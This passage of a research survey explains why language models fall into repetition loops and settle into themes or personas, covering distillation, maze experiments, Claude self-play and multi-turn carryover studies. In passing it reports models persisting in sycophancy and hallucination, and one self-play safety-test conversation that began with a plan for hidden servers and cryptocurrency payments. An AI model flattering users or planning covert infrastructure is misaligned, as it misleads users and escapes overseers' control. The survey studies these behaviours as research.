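| QwQ-32B | Teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

Within each family, smaller models looped more. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%, so the student must have learned something wrongly. Models also generally looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the problems that were hardest for it, compared with 13% on the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models, however, looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then got stuck repeating text that introduced it, which is a different failure from being unable to find the next step.

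In this account, the training text also contributes to loops. Reasoning traces contain many backward steps, such as restating facts, checking earlier work and starting again. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this is why reasoning models loop more than instruction-tuned models. The student learns these steps from the traces but takes them too often because it learns imperfectly.

### Why a hard step makes an easy one win

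Suppose at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p and restates an earlier fact with probability p. Restating is easy to learn because it is the same in every problem. The correct step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of n possible steps is correct. Pipis and colleagues ask what probabilities the student will learn.

Let q₀ be the student's probability for restating, and q₁ to qₙ its probabilities for the n candidate steps. Each candidate is correct in an equal share of the training examples. Training maximises the average log-probability of what the teacher did, which is

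p · ln q₀ + ((1 − p)/n) · (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

under the condition that all the q's add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another can't improve the average. The slopes must therefore be equal:

p / q₀ = (1 − p) / (n · qᵢ)

So each q is proportional to its weight in the average. The weights already sum to 1, as p + n × (1 − p)/n = 1, so q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

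With p = 0.3 and n = 5, restating keeps its probability of 0.3, while the correct step's 0.7 is split among five candidates at 0.14 each. Under greedy decoding, the teacher would choose the correct step, but the student restates the fact. The restatement doesn't change the problem, so the student faces the same choice and restates the fact again. The student gives restating the same probability as the teacher does, but restating wins because the correct step's probability is split. Three candidates would be enough, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23.

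Temperature changes how often the student goes backwards:

| Temperature | Restating | Correct step | The four wrong steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the temperature makes the student move, but mostly in wrong directions. The probability of the correct step never exceeds one in six, compared with 0.7 for the teacher, because at best all six options become equally likely.

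### Loops in a maze

To see whether real networks behave like this, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on a small maze. A start point leads to a junction, which splits into five separate paths to five end points. The model reads a shuffled list of connections and the name of the goal, then writes a walk. In the training walks, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Every step is easy except the one at the junction, where the model must work out which path ends at the goal.

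Under greedy decoding, the trained model bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, whereas choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened the paths, the correct choice became learnable and the loops disappeared. Smaller networks still looped, even on the short paths. A 12-layer model never went back from the junction to the start, a two-layer model did so about 10 times per maze, and a one-layer model about 53 times. This plausibly explains why small reasoning models loop more than large ones from the same family.

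In another version of the maze task, the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, so a model could recover from a bad guess. At temperature 1, the model reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap, because raising it breaks loops without supplying the knowledge the model lacks.

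The evidence connecting the maze to mathematics is weaker. Pipis and colleagues took the letter-pairing problem on which OpenThinker3-1.5B had got stuck, cut its text just before the final loop, and had both models continue from there. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and in one of the student's. So the student assigned less probability to useful steps, as the theory requires. But nobody has shown that it spread the missing probability over a set of easily confused alternatives, because steps in a real proof are hard to list and count.

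### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard. In a third version of the maze, each training walk took one of the five paths at random, went to the end, and returned to the start if the path was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, with errors of about 0.05 either way, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. At successive visits to the junction, the same path was the most probable about 80% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable path, however small its lead, so the model kept trying one or two paths and reached the goal in only 44% of mazes.

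The model's preference for a path must come largely from what the network learned, and can't come only from copying its own recent behaviour. Its second choice was also the same at 60% of successive visits, although greedy decoding never selects it. Unrelated errors would match only about a fifth of the time.

Raising the temperature works well here. At the positive temperatures that Pipis and colleagues tried, the model reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 its walks were as long as a perfect learner's. A little randomness is enough to correct small errors. Changing the training data worked even better. When the training walks had a 0.1 lower probability of taking each path they had already tried, the model stopped revisiting paths even under greedy decoding.

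When OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, it made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several times. This resembles the maze, but at temperature 0.7 the teacher escaped the contradiction in all 50 continuations, and OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student, did so in only 19. The student's errors were therefore much larger than the slight preferences in the maze, and both mechanisms probably contributed to the loop.

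### Self-reinforcement as a catalyst

In the maze with the hard junction, as the loop continued, the model's probability of jumping back to the start stayed roughly constant in the version with exploration and mostly fell in the version without it. The model looped anyway because greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, and jumping back remained the most probable. So loops can start, and even continue, without self-reinforcement.

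A small change to the training data can also add self-reinforcement. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand training walks with a walk that went back and forth between start and junction forever. The model trained on this data behaved normally at first, but after a few returns its probability of jumping back rose towards 1. This makes sense if we think of the text so far as evidence of what kind of walk it is. Endless loops are rare in the training data, but a walk that has already gone back ten times is very probably one of them.

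In the version without exploration, this change raised the average number of returns at temperature 0.2 from about 6 to about 34. Pipis and colleagues therefore describe growing confidence as a catalyst, which makes an existing loop harder to leave. The effect was much weaker in the maze where all paths were equally good, since at most temperatures sampling broke the repetition before the confidence could build. (These are corrected figures. After the first version of the paper, Taehyun Kim pointed out a technical error in the maze experiments, and the researchers retrained the affected models. The main conclusions survived, and the error didn't affect the results on real reasoning models.)

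### Circling before repeating

If loops begin with a failure to make progress, there should be signs of trouble before any text repeats. *Circular Reasoning* looks for such signs with LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops. Some require long, exact arithmetic, such as computing square roots to hundreds of digits, and others require keeping track of many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of the LoopBench tasks, compared with 7% of AIME problems under the same settings.

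The loops were either numerical loops, in which the model repeats a string of digits, or statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, including base models. Statement loops occurred in under 3% of tasks in base and instruction-tuned models but reached 45% in the 7-billion-parameter student. This difference fits the idea that models learn the backward steps from reasoning traces.

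*Circular Reasoning* links statement loops to impasses, where the model can't find a solution but keeps trying. To trace how a loop develops, the researchers averaged the network's internal activity over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. Before a statement loop began, the text was already cycling regularly through the same few clusters, although the wording still varied. Just before the repetition began, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent and received more of the model's attention.

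The researchers tried to turn these signs into an alarm. A simple classifier gives sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher when the network's activity looks more like that of a loop. The alarm then keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

where r is the average score of normal text. The total grows only if the scores stay above normal, and the alarm sounds when it remains above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models it caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops early, on average roughly 35 to 50 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of runs that never looped. So the warning signs are real, but they don't mean that a loop is inevitable.

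Once the text repeats, the paper attributes the loop's persistence to a V-shaped pattern of attention, in which the model attends mostly to the first few tokens of the context and the most recent ones. As repeated sentences fill the recent part, they take up more of the attention, which makes the next repetition more likely. This is another version of the copying account. The researchers observed the pattern without altering it, so the evidence that it sustains loops is weaker than the evidence from experiments that switched off parts of a network.

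On one point *Circular Reasoning* appears to contradict Pipis and colleagues. It reports no significant relation between looping and either model size or distillation, and concludes that limited capacity is not the cause. But its own results look different once the two kinds of loop are separated:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 37% |
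| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |

In both families, larger models had fewer statement loops, as Pipis and colleagues would predict. Numerical loops showed no such trend, and in the Qwen3 family they became more common with size, so they probably have a different cause. A long decimal expansion may contain a real run of zeros, which gives any model repetition to copy, however well it has learned. The disagreement about distillation is harder to resolve. One 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on only 15% of tasks, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B, so distillation evidently doesn't always make a model prone to looping.

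### Repeating when there is nothing left to say

Missing knowledge can also lead to repetition outside mathematics. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. A model that has used up the right answers must stop, invent something or repeat itself. The researchers used greedy decoding and counted the correct, invented and repeated items.

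The smaller models in the Pythia family mostly repeated earlier items, and the larger ones invented more. More training had the same effect as larger size. After only 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself, and with more training it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction-tuned models also tended to repeat less and invent more. When Ivgi and colleagues asked about people who don't exist, models with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, and larger models invented over 30%.

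A single text could go through the same stages in reverse, starting with correct answers, then invented ones, and finally repetition. Ivgi and colleagues describe repetition as the simplest of several fallbacks that a model uses when it lacks the knowledge to continue. Repeating an item resembles the easy backward step in the maze, because an item already on the list is always available and fits the format. Sampling made repetition rarer but produced more false answers, just as a higher temperature sent the student down wrong paths.

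Uncertainty here means a lack of knowledge, which need not appear in the next-token distribution, so this explanation is compatible with the high confidence of models while looping. A model that hasn't learned a sixth colour can still assign nearly all the probability to "blue" as the next word. The experiment also uses a numbered list of 25 items, which discourages the model from stopping. It therefore shows what models do when they have to continue without the facts, but not how often ordinary loops begin that way.

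### One corpus, different results

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, September 2026), a comparison by an independent researcher, suggests that models of the same size trained on the same text don't behave alike. They should if the training data decided whether a model loops. Vera Zúñiga started each of 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step he took the most probable next token, then fed back only the latest two tokens. He counted how many runs ended on a single token that kept repeating.

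He calls a model a funnel if at least 30% of the starts end on a self-repeating token and at least 30% end on the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels. Four small models, Pythia, GPT-Neo, RWKV and Mamba, were all trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text, and had between about 125 and 170 million parameters. In Pythia, 43% of starts ended on a self-repeating token, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo and none in RWKV or Mamba. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, so the general type of network doesn't explain the difference between them.

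The larger GPT-Neo models often reached the line break token, as Pythia did, but then moved on from it. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text may determine where a model tends to go, while something else about the trained network determines whether it stays there. He also tested the theory of high-inflow words. The tokens on which models ended did have high inflow, but only because they were common. They had higher inflow than other tokens of similar frequency in just one of 13 models.

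These results give little evidence about loops in ordinary text, because the models saw only two tokens at a time and had no prompt. According to Vera Zúñiga's companion study, the self-repeating endpoints vanished in four of six models once the window grew to 16 tokens, and adding nine tokens of text in front could turn a funnel into a non-funnel. He didn't measure whether funnels loop more when generating text. Models from different families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and much else, so the comparison can't identify what causes the difference. Li and colleagues changed the training and found that repetition fell, and an observational comparison can't overturn that result. At most, it is evidence against the claim that the corpus alone determines whether a model loops.

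### Starting a loop and keeping it going

The learning and copying accounts mostly explain different stages of a loop. Imperfect learning explains why a model returns to something it has already written, and copying explains why the repetition is then so hard to stop.

One of Pipis and colleagues' tests separates the effect of repetitive text from that of imperfect learning. In the problem about numbers divisible by 22, the student eventually got stuck listing the same sums. The teacher had escaped easily from an earlier part of the same response, but when the researchers gave it the text up to the point where the student got stuck, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop. The teacher hadn't lost any knowledge in between, so the student's repetitive text must have caused it to loop. Copying is the obvious explanation, although the teacher may also have found this step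 difficult.

How much copying is needed to explain a loop depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding can keep choosing a backward step with probability 0.3 forever if the five alternatives have probability 0.14 each. Under sampling at temperature 1, the same step repeats only about 0.4 more times on average (0.3/0.7). At temperature 0.2 its probability rises to 0.90, which gives about nine repeats, not far from the six or so returns that Pipis and colleagues measured in the maze. Imperfect learning alone can therefore explain endless loops under greedy decoding and short ones under sampling. If a model repeats itself for pages at an ordinary temperature, the probability it assigns to the repeated text must have increased during the run.

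The two sides still disagree about whether the first repetition or the self-reinforcement that follows matters more. Li and colleagues treat self-reinforcement as a side effect of the training data, while Xu and colleagues made loops rarer by training directly against self-reinforcement. Results from unlikelihood training suggest that the first repetition matters more, since the method nearly eliminated repeated sentences without removing self-reinforcement.

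## The case that the same feedback fixes themes and personas

In a repetition loop, each copy of a sentence makes another copy more likely. If meaning and tone reinforce themselves in the same way, a warm reply should make the next one a little warmer, and a conversation could settle on one theme or persona without ever repeating a sentence. This idea became popular after Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025.

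### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them very open instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of conversations, the two soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and later wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or blank messages. Anthropic gives no exact share for these spiritual endings. Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole sequence, but Anthropic's figure covers only the discussion of consciousness.

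The researchers also counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns each:

| Word or emoji | Average uses per conversation | Conversations that contain it | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| "dance" | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| "eternal" | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| "love" | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| Dizzy star | 29.5 | 65.5% | 511 |
| Spiral | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |
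| Folded hands | 13.1 | 42.5% | 136 |

The vocabulary was much the same everywhere, but the emojis varied a lot. An average of 15 spirals over 200 conversations makes about 3,000 in total, so a single conversation produced roughly nine-tenths of them. At about 90 spirals per turn, that conversation had probably come close to a verbatim loop of one symbol. It was an exception, though, and most of the conversations reached the same theme without anything so extreme. (The counts cover whole conversations, so they can't show whether the theme grew from turn to turn.)

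The outcome depended heavily on the set-up. When the two instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual phase. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. One of these began with a plan for hidden servers and cryptocurrency payments and ended in Buddhist phrases. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to behave like this and saw no other state like it.

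Newer Claude models may do this less. *Section 5*, an outside summary of the welfare assessment for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports less spiritual behaviour than in earlier models. This is second-hand evidence from an automated audit, and it doesn't show how two copies of the newer model would end a free conversation.

### A small bias, returned every turn

Scott Alexander proposed an influential explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that starts with an example from image generation. If someone asks ChatGPT to reproduce an image exactly, then to reproduce the result, and so on, the people in it eventually become monstrous caricatures of black people. Alexander suggests that the system has a very slight bias towards adding diversity, which is almost impossible to notice in one picture. The effect builds up because each round starts from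 an image that the bias has already altered, until the bias can only change the image further by exaggerating.

Alexander thinks Claude has a similarly slight bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss. In his view, a chatbot simulates a character, and giving that character some traits also gives it others that usually go with them. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and he thinks the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie". The bias doesn't show when someone asks about flatworm genetics, because the question keeps the answer on topic. When two copies of Claude talk with no set topic, nothing counters the bias, so each reply strengthens it further. Alexander calls this "just a theory".

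A simple equation helps to show what the theory needs. Let xₜ be the strength of the theme in turn t, b the amount that the model's bias adds each turn, and g the gain, which is the fraction of the theme's present strength that carries over into the next reply:

xₜ₊₁ = g · xₜ + b

With a gain of 0.5, the theme levels off at 2b, and with a gain of 0.9 it levels off at 10b. If the gain is exactly 1, the theme grows by b every turn and reaches 30b after 30 turns. With a gain of 1.1, it reaches about 165b in the same time. So even when a model's output becomes its input, a small bias stays fairly small unless the gain is close to 1 or higher.

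The best argument that loops and settled personas share one dynamic comes from self-play, where the gain should be high. A human user lowers the gain by changing the subject, losing interest or asking for something practical. A second copy of the same model has the same bias, so it reinforces the theme. The conversation also stays in the context, so by turn 20 the model has many earlier examples of the theme to follow as well as the latest message. If themes reinforce themselves as repeated tokens do, the gain should rise as these examples accumulate, and the conversation should become harder to redirect.

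Bowman and Fish, who had both run these experiments at Anthropic, discussed Alexander's explanation in *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. Bowman thought it was about right. In his view, fine-tuning teaches the models to take conversations in a warmer and more curious direction, and 50 rounds of that produce mantras and spiral emojis. He had also tried to steer conversations towards a kind of doom-laden prophecy that people had posted online, but got almost none of it.

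Kyle Fish was not surprised that two copies would go to some extreme, but he was surprised that it was nearly always the same one. He suggested that this tendency might be only slightly stronger than the others. Feedback makes that plausible, because if two tendencies start out equal and one grows by 15% a turn while the other grows by 10%, the first will be almost four times as strong after 30 turns. But the same reasoning applies to any other theme, so it can't predict which one will dominate. Alexander relies on the character that training gave the model to explain that.

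### Why the conversations went quiet

Bowman also said that when these conversations run for a long time, they go from manic to peaceful and then to almost empty, with many turns of nothing and perhaps a single candle emoji. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that this is odd if each model picks up and exaggerates what the other has written, because the conversation should then become more and more manic. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails. If feedback strengthened the talk of consciousness, for example, the philosophy should keep getting deeper, but the conversations pass through several distinct phases.

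People on internet forums have argued that silence is where entropy is lowest. On this account, each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so the two sides grow more alike in topic and tone, and fewer continuations remain plausible. Eventually there is nothing new to write, which leaves only repetition or silence. The argument is informal and came without measurements. It also moves too quickly from training to behaviour, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting existing text, not for writing text that is easy to predict. Nor does low entropy have to mean silence, since a verbatim loop also has very low entropy and can run for pages.

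Another forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, keeps the feedback but changes what it amplifies. Each turn might make the conversation simpler, more about itself, more confident or harder to contradict. If the conversation grows simpler, feedback would make it wind down, because positions converge and leave less to discuss. "Everything is one" is about as simple as a philosophical claim can be. This answers Collier's objection, which assumes that feedback amplifies enthusiasm. But it also makes the theory very flexible, because almost any ending will fit if one can choose the amplified property after seeing how the conversation ended.

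The silence may also have a more ordinary cause. When the two instances were free to stop, they finished after about seven turns, once they had thanked each other. In the 30-turn conversations they had to continue, so they had to answer each farewell, and the natural answer to a farewell is a shorter one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would explain the near-empty messages without appealing to entropy. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* also suggests that the models seek out bliss because they prefer it, but the early endings count against this, since models that were free to stop usually did so before reaching bliss.

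### Paraphrases that go back and forth

Free conversations are hard to analyse because so much changes at once. Repeated paraphrasing is simpler, and Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which each version resembled the one from two rounds before, is the best-controlled evidence that models settle when they work on their own output. To measure the effect, they used the edit distance d between two texts, which is the share of the text that one would have to change to turn one into the other. Their periodicity score over M rounds is

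τ = 1 − (average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) for i = 3 to M)

where Tᵢ is the version after round i. A score of 1 means that every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. A single paraphrase typically differs from its source by 0.68, so two versions that were no closer than that would score about 0.32. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

The alternation was hard to disrupt. A higher temperature made the versions differ more, but they kept alternating until the text turned into nonsense. A prompt that demanded more grammatical variety lowered the score only from 0.80 to 0.67. The researchers also altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms barely lowered the score, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The cycle therefore recovers from small changes, which is part of what "attractor" is supposed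 to mean.

The models also became more confident as the rounds went on. Each new version became easier to predict from the previous one, and vice versa. This happened even when Llama 3 8B predicted text that other models had written, so several models evidently share whatever the paraphrases converge on.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, but this can't be the kind that sustains repetition loops, because the model was given only the latest version of the text. A better explanation is that, for any given sentence, the models have a few phrasings they are most likely to produce. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so the model goes from phrasing A to phrasing B, then back to A because it is the most likely option other than B. When the researchers also gave the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the texts repeated every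 three rounds instead of every two, which supports this explanation. In the other tasks that produced a two-round cycle, such as translating back and forth, each step can also easily undo the one before it.

This counts against the idea of a single feedback, but not against Alexander's argument. His image example has the same structure, since the system receives only the latest picture and applies its bias again. Such a process can converge without any memory of earlier rounds, whereas a repetition loop needs earlier rounds to copy from. In both cases output becomes input, but that is true of everything a language model writes.

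The cycles also depended on carrying forward the most probable candidate in each round. Picking a candidate at random instead reduced periodicity while largely preserving the meaning. Ordinary conversations involve some of this randomness, so they should settle less firmly than these paraphrases did.

Whether repeated rewriting settles at all depends on the instructions. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, started an 8-billion-parameter model from one sentence about the power of music to connect people and had it rewrite its own output 50 times. One prompt asked for slightly more natural wording with exactly the same meaning. The other asked the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny measured the similarity between texts on a scale adjusted to match human judgements, where 1 means the same meaning:

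| Prompt | Similarity to previous version | Similarity to original sentence | Stable clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the wording | 0.82–0.95 | About 0.75 | One to five |
| Negate the idea | Mostly 0.2–0.6 | Mostly below 0.2 | None |

Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls whether the text settles or wanders. That claim is too strong for a test of one model and one starting sentence, and the result is partly built into the prompts, since one tells the model to keep the meaning and the other to reverse it. The same run also had five, two or one stable clusters, depending on how tight a cluster had to be. And Tacheny calls the centre of each cluster an attractor without checking whether the text returns to it after a disturbance. But the second prompt is still a useful counterexample, because the model worked on its own output at every step and the text didn't settle.

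Anthropic did not instruct the models in its self-play experiment to keep their conversations stable or to change them. The models' own habits, such as agreeing with the other speaker and building on what they wrote, must therefore have kept the conversations moving in one direction.

### How long one turn's influence lasts

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how much a behaviour in one turn raises the chance of the same behaviour in the next, which none of the experiments above did. They studied three behaviours: hallucination (giving a false answer), refusal and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). In each conversation, they asked one of three open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, a series of questions and noted after each answer whether the behaviour had occurred. For each model and each of six question sets, they ran 100 conversations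 of 20 alternating user and model turns, with greedy decoding.

They treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, "behaviour present" and "behaviour absent". Let a be the probability that the behaviour occurs again after it has just occurred, and d the probability that it stays absent after it was absent. Their measure of carryover is the trace of the chain's transition matrix, which is simply a + d. If the previous answer makes no difference, the behaviour has the same probability p in both cases. Then a = p and d = 1 − p, so the trace is exactly 1. Anything above 1 means that the behaviour tends to persist. These are the averages over the three models:

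| Behaviour | Question set | a | d | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination | TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| Sycophancy | User is right but unsure | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Sycophancy | User is wrong but sure | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 |

The mean trace was 1.31. Two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had similar values on the hallucination and sycophancy questions, from 0.99 to 1.40.

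The trace also determines how quickly the influence fades. If rₜ is the probability of refusing in turn t, then the probability in the next turn is

rₜ₊₁ = a · rₜ + (1 − d) · (1 − rₜ) = (a + d − 1) · rₜ + (1 − d)

This has the same form as the equation for a growing theme. The gain is a + d − 1, which mathematicians call the second eigenvalue of the chain. For refusal on SORRY-Bench it is 0.57. If two conversations differ only in whether the model has just refused, each further turn multiplies the difference between them by 0.57:

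| Turns later | Chance of refusal after a refusal | Chance of refusal after an answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 | Under 0.01 |

After five turns, only 6% of the influence remains. For hallucination, with a gain of about 0.12, about 1% remains after two turns. Refusal does persist, since a run of refusals lasts ten turns on average, compared with about four if each answer were independent. But the model keeps leaving refusal and returning to it, and in the long run it refuses about 77% of the time however the conversation began. For refusal to be an absorbing state, a would have to equal 1.

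A gain of 0.57 is well below what a runaway theme requires, but it isn't strong evidence against one, because the gain can never exceed 1 in a chain with fixed probabilities and so the method could not have detected runaway growth. Detecting it would require checking whether a behaviour becomes more likely the more often it has already occurred. Simhi and colleagues partly tested this by comparing unbroken runs of a behaviour with shorter ones. An occurrence two or three turns back still raised the probability, so carryover does build up with repetition, as it does for repeated sentences, but most of the effect in this experiment came from the latest turn.

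For each behaviour, Simhi and colleagues also averaged the model's internal activity at the start of answers that showed the behaviour and of answers that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across all models and question sets, larger angles went with larger traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They call this a "geometric trap" that confines the model to its past behaviour, though they acknowledge they haven't shown causation. A large angle doesn't seem to be enough to produce persistence, because when they put the questions in random order, most of the persistence disappeared even though the angles stayed about the same.

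### Would similar questions have the same effect?

The random order raises a more basic problem, because in the main experiment the researchers arranged the questions so that each was close in meaning to the one before, to imitate a coherent conversation. A question about making a weapon would then probably follow another dangerous question, and a model with no memory would be likely to refuse both.

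An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model treats every question independently, refusing 95% of questions on one topic and 30% on another. Each conversation stays on one topic, and half the conversations are about each. The model then refuses 62.5% of all questions. But after a refusal, the conversation is probably about the first topic, so the chance of another refusal is 79%. After an answer, the chance of another answer is 66%. The trace, which is the sum of these two probabilities, is 1.45, even though the previous answer had no influence on the next.

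When the questions were in random order, the mean trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06, and the trace for refusal fell from about 1.58 to between 1.04 and 1.09. Simhi and colleagues take this to mean that carryover needs a coherent conversation. We would also expect this drop if similar questions had caused most of the persistence. Random order removes both the coherence and the similarity, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

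The paper includes a partial control. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, it takes questions that received both kinds of answer in different conversations and compares what the model did after each kind of previous answer. The behaviour still tended to persist. The reported probabilities add up to traces between 1.03 and 1.20, including 1.17 and 1.05 for the two refusal sets. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the main results, because they come from one model and only from questions whose answers varied. But they suggest that carryover is real and that similar questions account for much of the 1.58.

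Questions that the same model answered more than once provide further evidence for a real effect. In coherent conversations, between 9% and 33% of these questions, depending on the question set, received both kinds of answer. Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so the difference must have come from the rest of the conversation. But that includes the earlier questions as well as the previous answers, and either could have changed the result.

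If the true gain is no more than 0.2, a turn has almost no influence two turns later, since 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04. Carryover this weak could not hold a conversation to one theme for 30 turns while someone else keeps asking new questions. In self-play, nobody else asks questions and each reply sets the topic for the next, so the similarity between turns, which is a nuisance in this experiment, becomes part of the feedback. That fits Anthropic's finding that free conversations usually ended in the spiritual state, and that this was much rarer when the model had a task.

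## The case that a long context works as evidence about who is speaking

A model could keep to one persona for hundreds of turns even if no turn strengthened the next. Someone who learns on page 1 of a novel that the narrator is a ship's doctor still expects a doctor's vocabulary on page 200. A network trained to predict text must use such clues too. On this account, the model in effect estimates what kind of speaker produced the context and continues as that speaker would. The persona becomes stable because evidence about the speaker accumulates. Old text keeps its influence as long as it stays in the context, whereas the carryover that Simhi and colleagues measured fades within a few turns.

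### A character with little behind it

In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) applied this idea to chat assistants. The essay starts from base models, which have to infer hidden facts about whoever produced a text to predict it well. nostalgebraist calls the model a simulator and the character it writes a simulacrum.

Post-training then has the simulator continue text by a helpful AI assistant. When developers first tried this, the training data contained no such assistant, so the model had only a sparse description to work from, essentially that the character was helpful, honest and harmless. Commenting on *the void*, nostalgebraist wrote that most of the assistants' noticeable qualities were either chosen by people early on or came from the models filling in what nobody had specified. Later models can fill some of these gaps from their training data, which includes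 what people have written about how assistants behave and how AI might turn against its makers.

If the character is only loosely specified, a long conversation can do much to determine who is speaking. Ko and Geiping therefore cite the essay as a possible link between persona drift and the regions where self-play conversations end.

*jan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the essay underestimates post-training. It argues that with enough reinforcement learning (training on rewards), a model develops new circuits instead of just picking out an existing character. It says that when someone asks about restaurants, researchers who look inside the model find a circuit about restaurants and no sign of a prediction about what an assistant would say. In a reply, nostalgebraist asked which results showed this. He pointed to evidence that models represent the assistant as a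 character and that these representations affect behaviour, but he agreed that nobody had similar evidence of a model representing the simulator itself.

The account may fit newer models less well. In April 2026, nostalgebraist reported in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants' personas seemed to be getting less coherent even as the models became more capable.

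### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the account precise. Suppose the speaker is one of two characters, A or B, and B has a prior probability of 0.1, meaning its probability before any text. B uses a certain marker phrase in 60% of turns and A uses it in 40%. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of P(B)/P(A):

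- At the start, the log-odds are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197.
- A turn with the marker adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.
- A turn without it adds ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405.

So only the net number of markers matters, that is, the turns with the marker minus the turns without it:

| Net markers | Log-odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.98 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 0.86 |
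| 15 | 3.88 | 0.98 |

If B is the speaker, the text gains 0.2 net markers per turn on average, so it takes about 30 turns to reach six.

A passage's weight depends on how much more likely one character is to write it than the other. A sentence that B is 100 times as likely as A to write adds 4.6 to the log-odds, which is more than eleven markers add together. If both are equally likely to write a sentence, it adds nothing, even if it appears in every turn.

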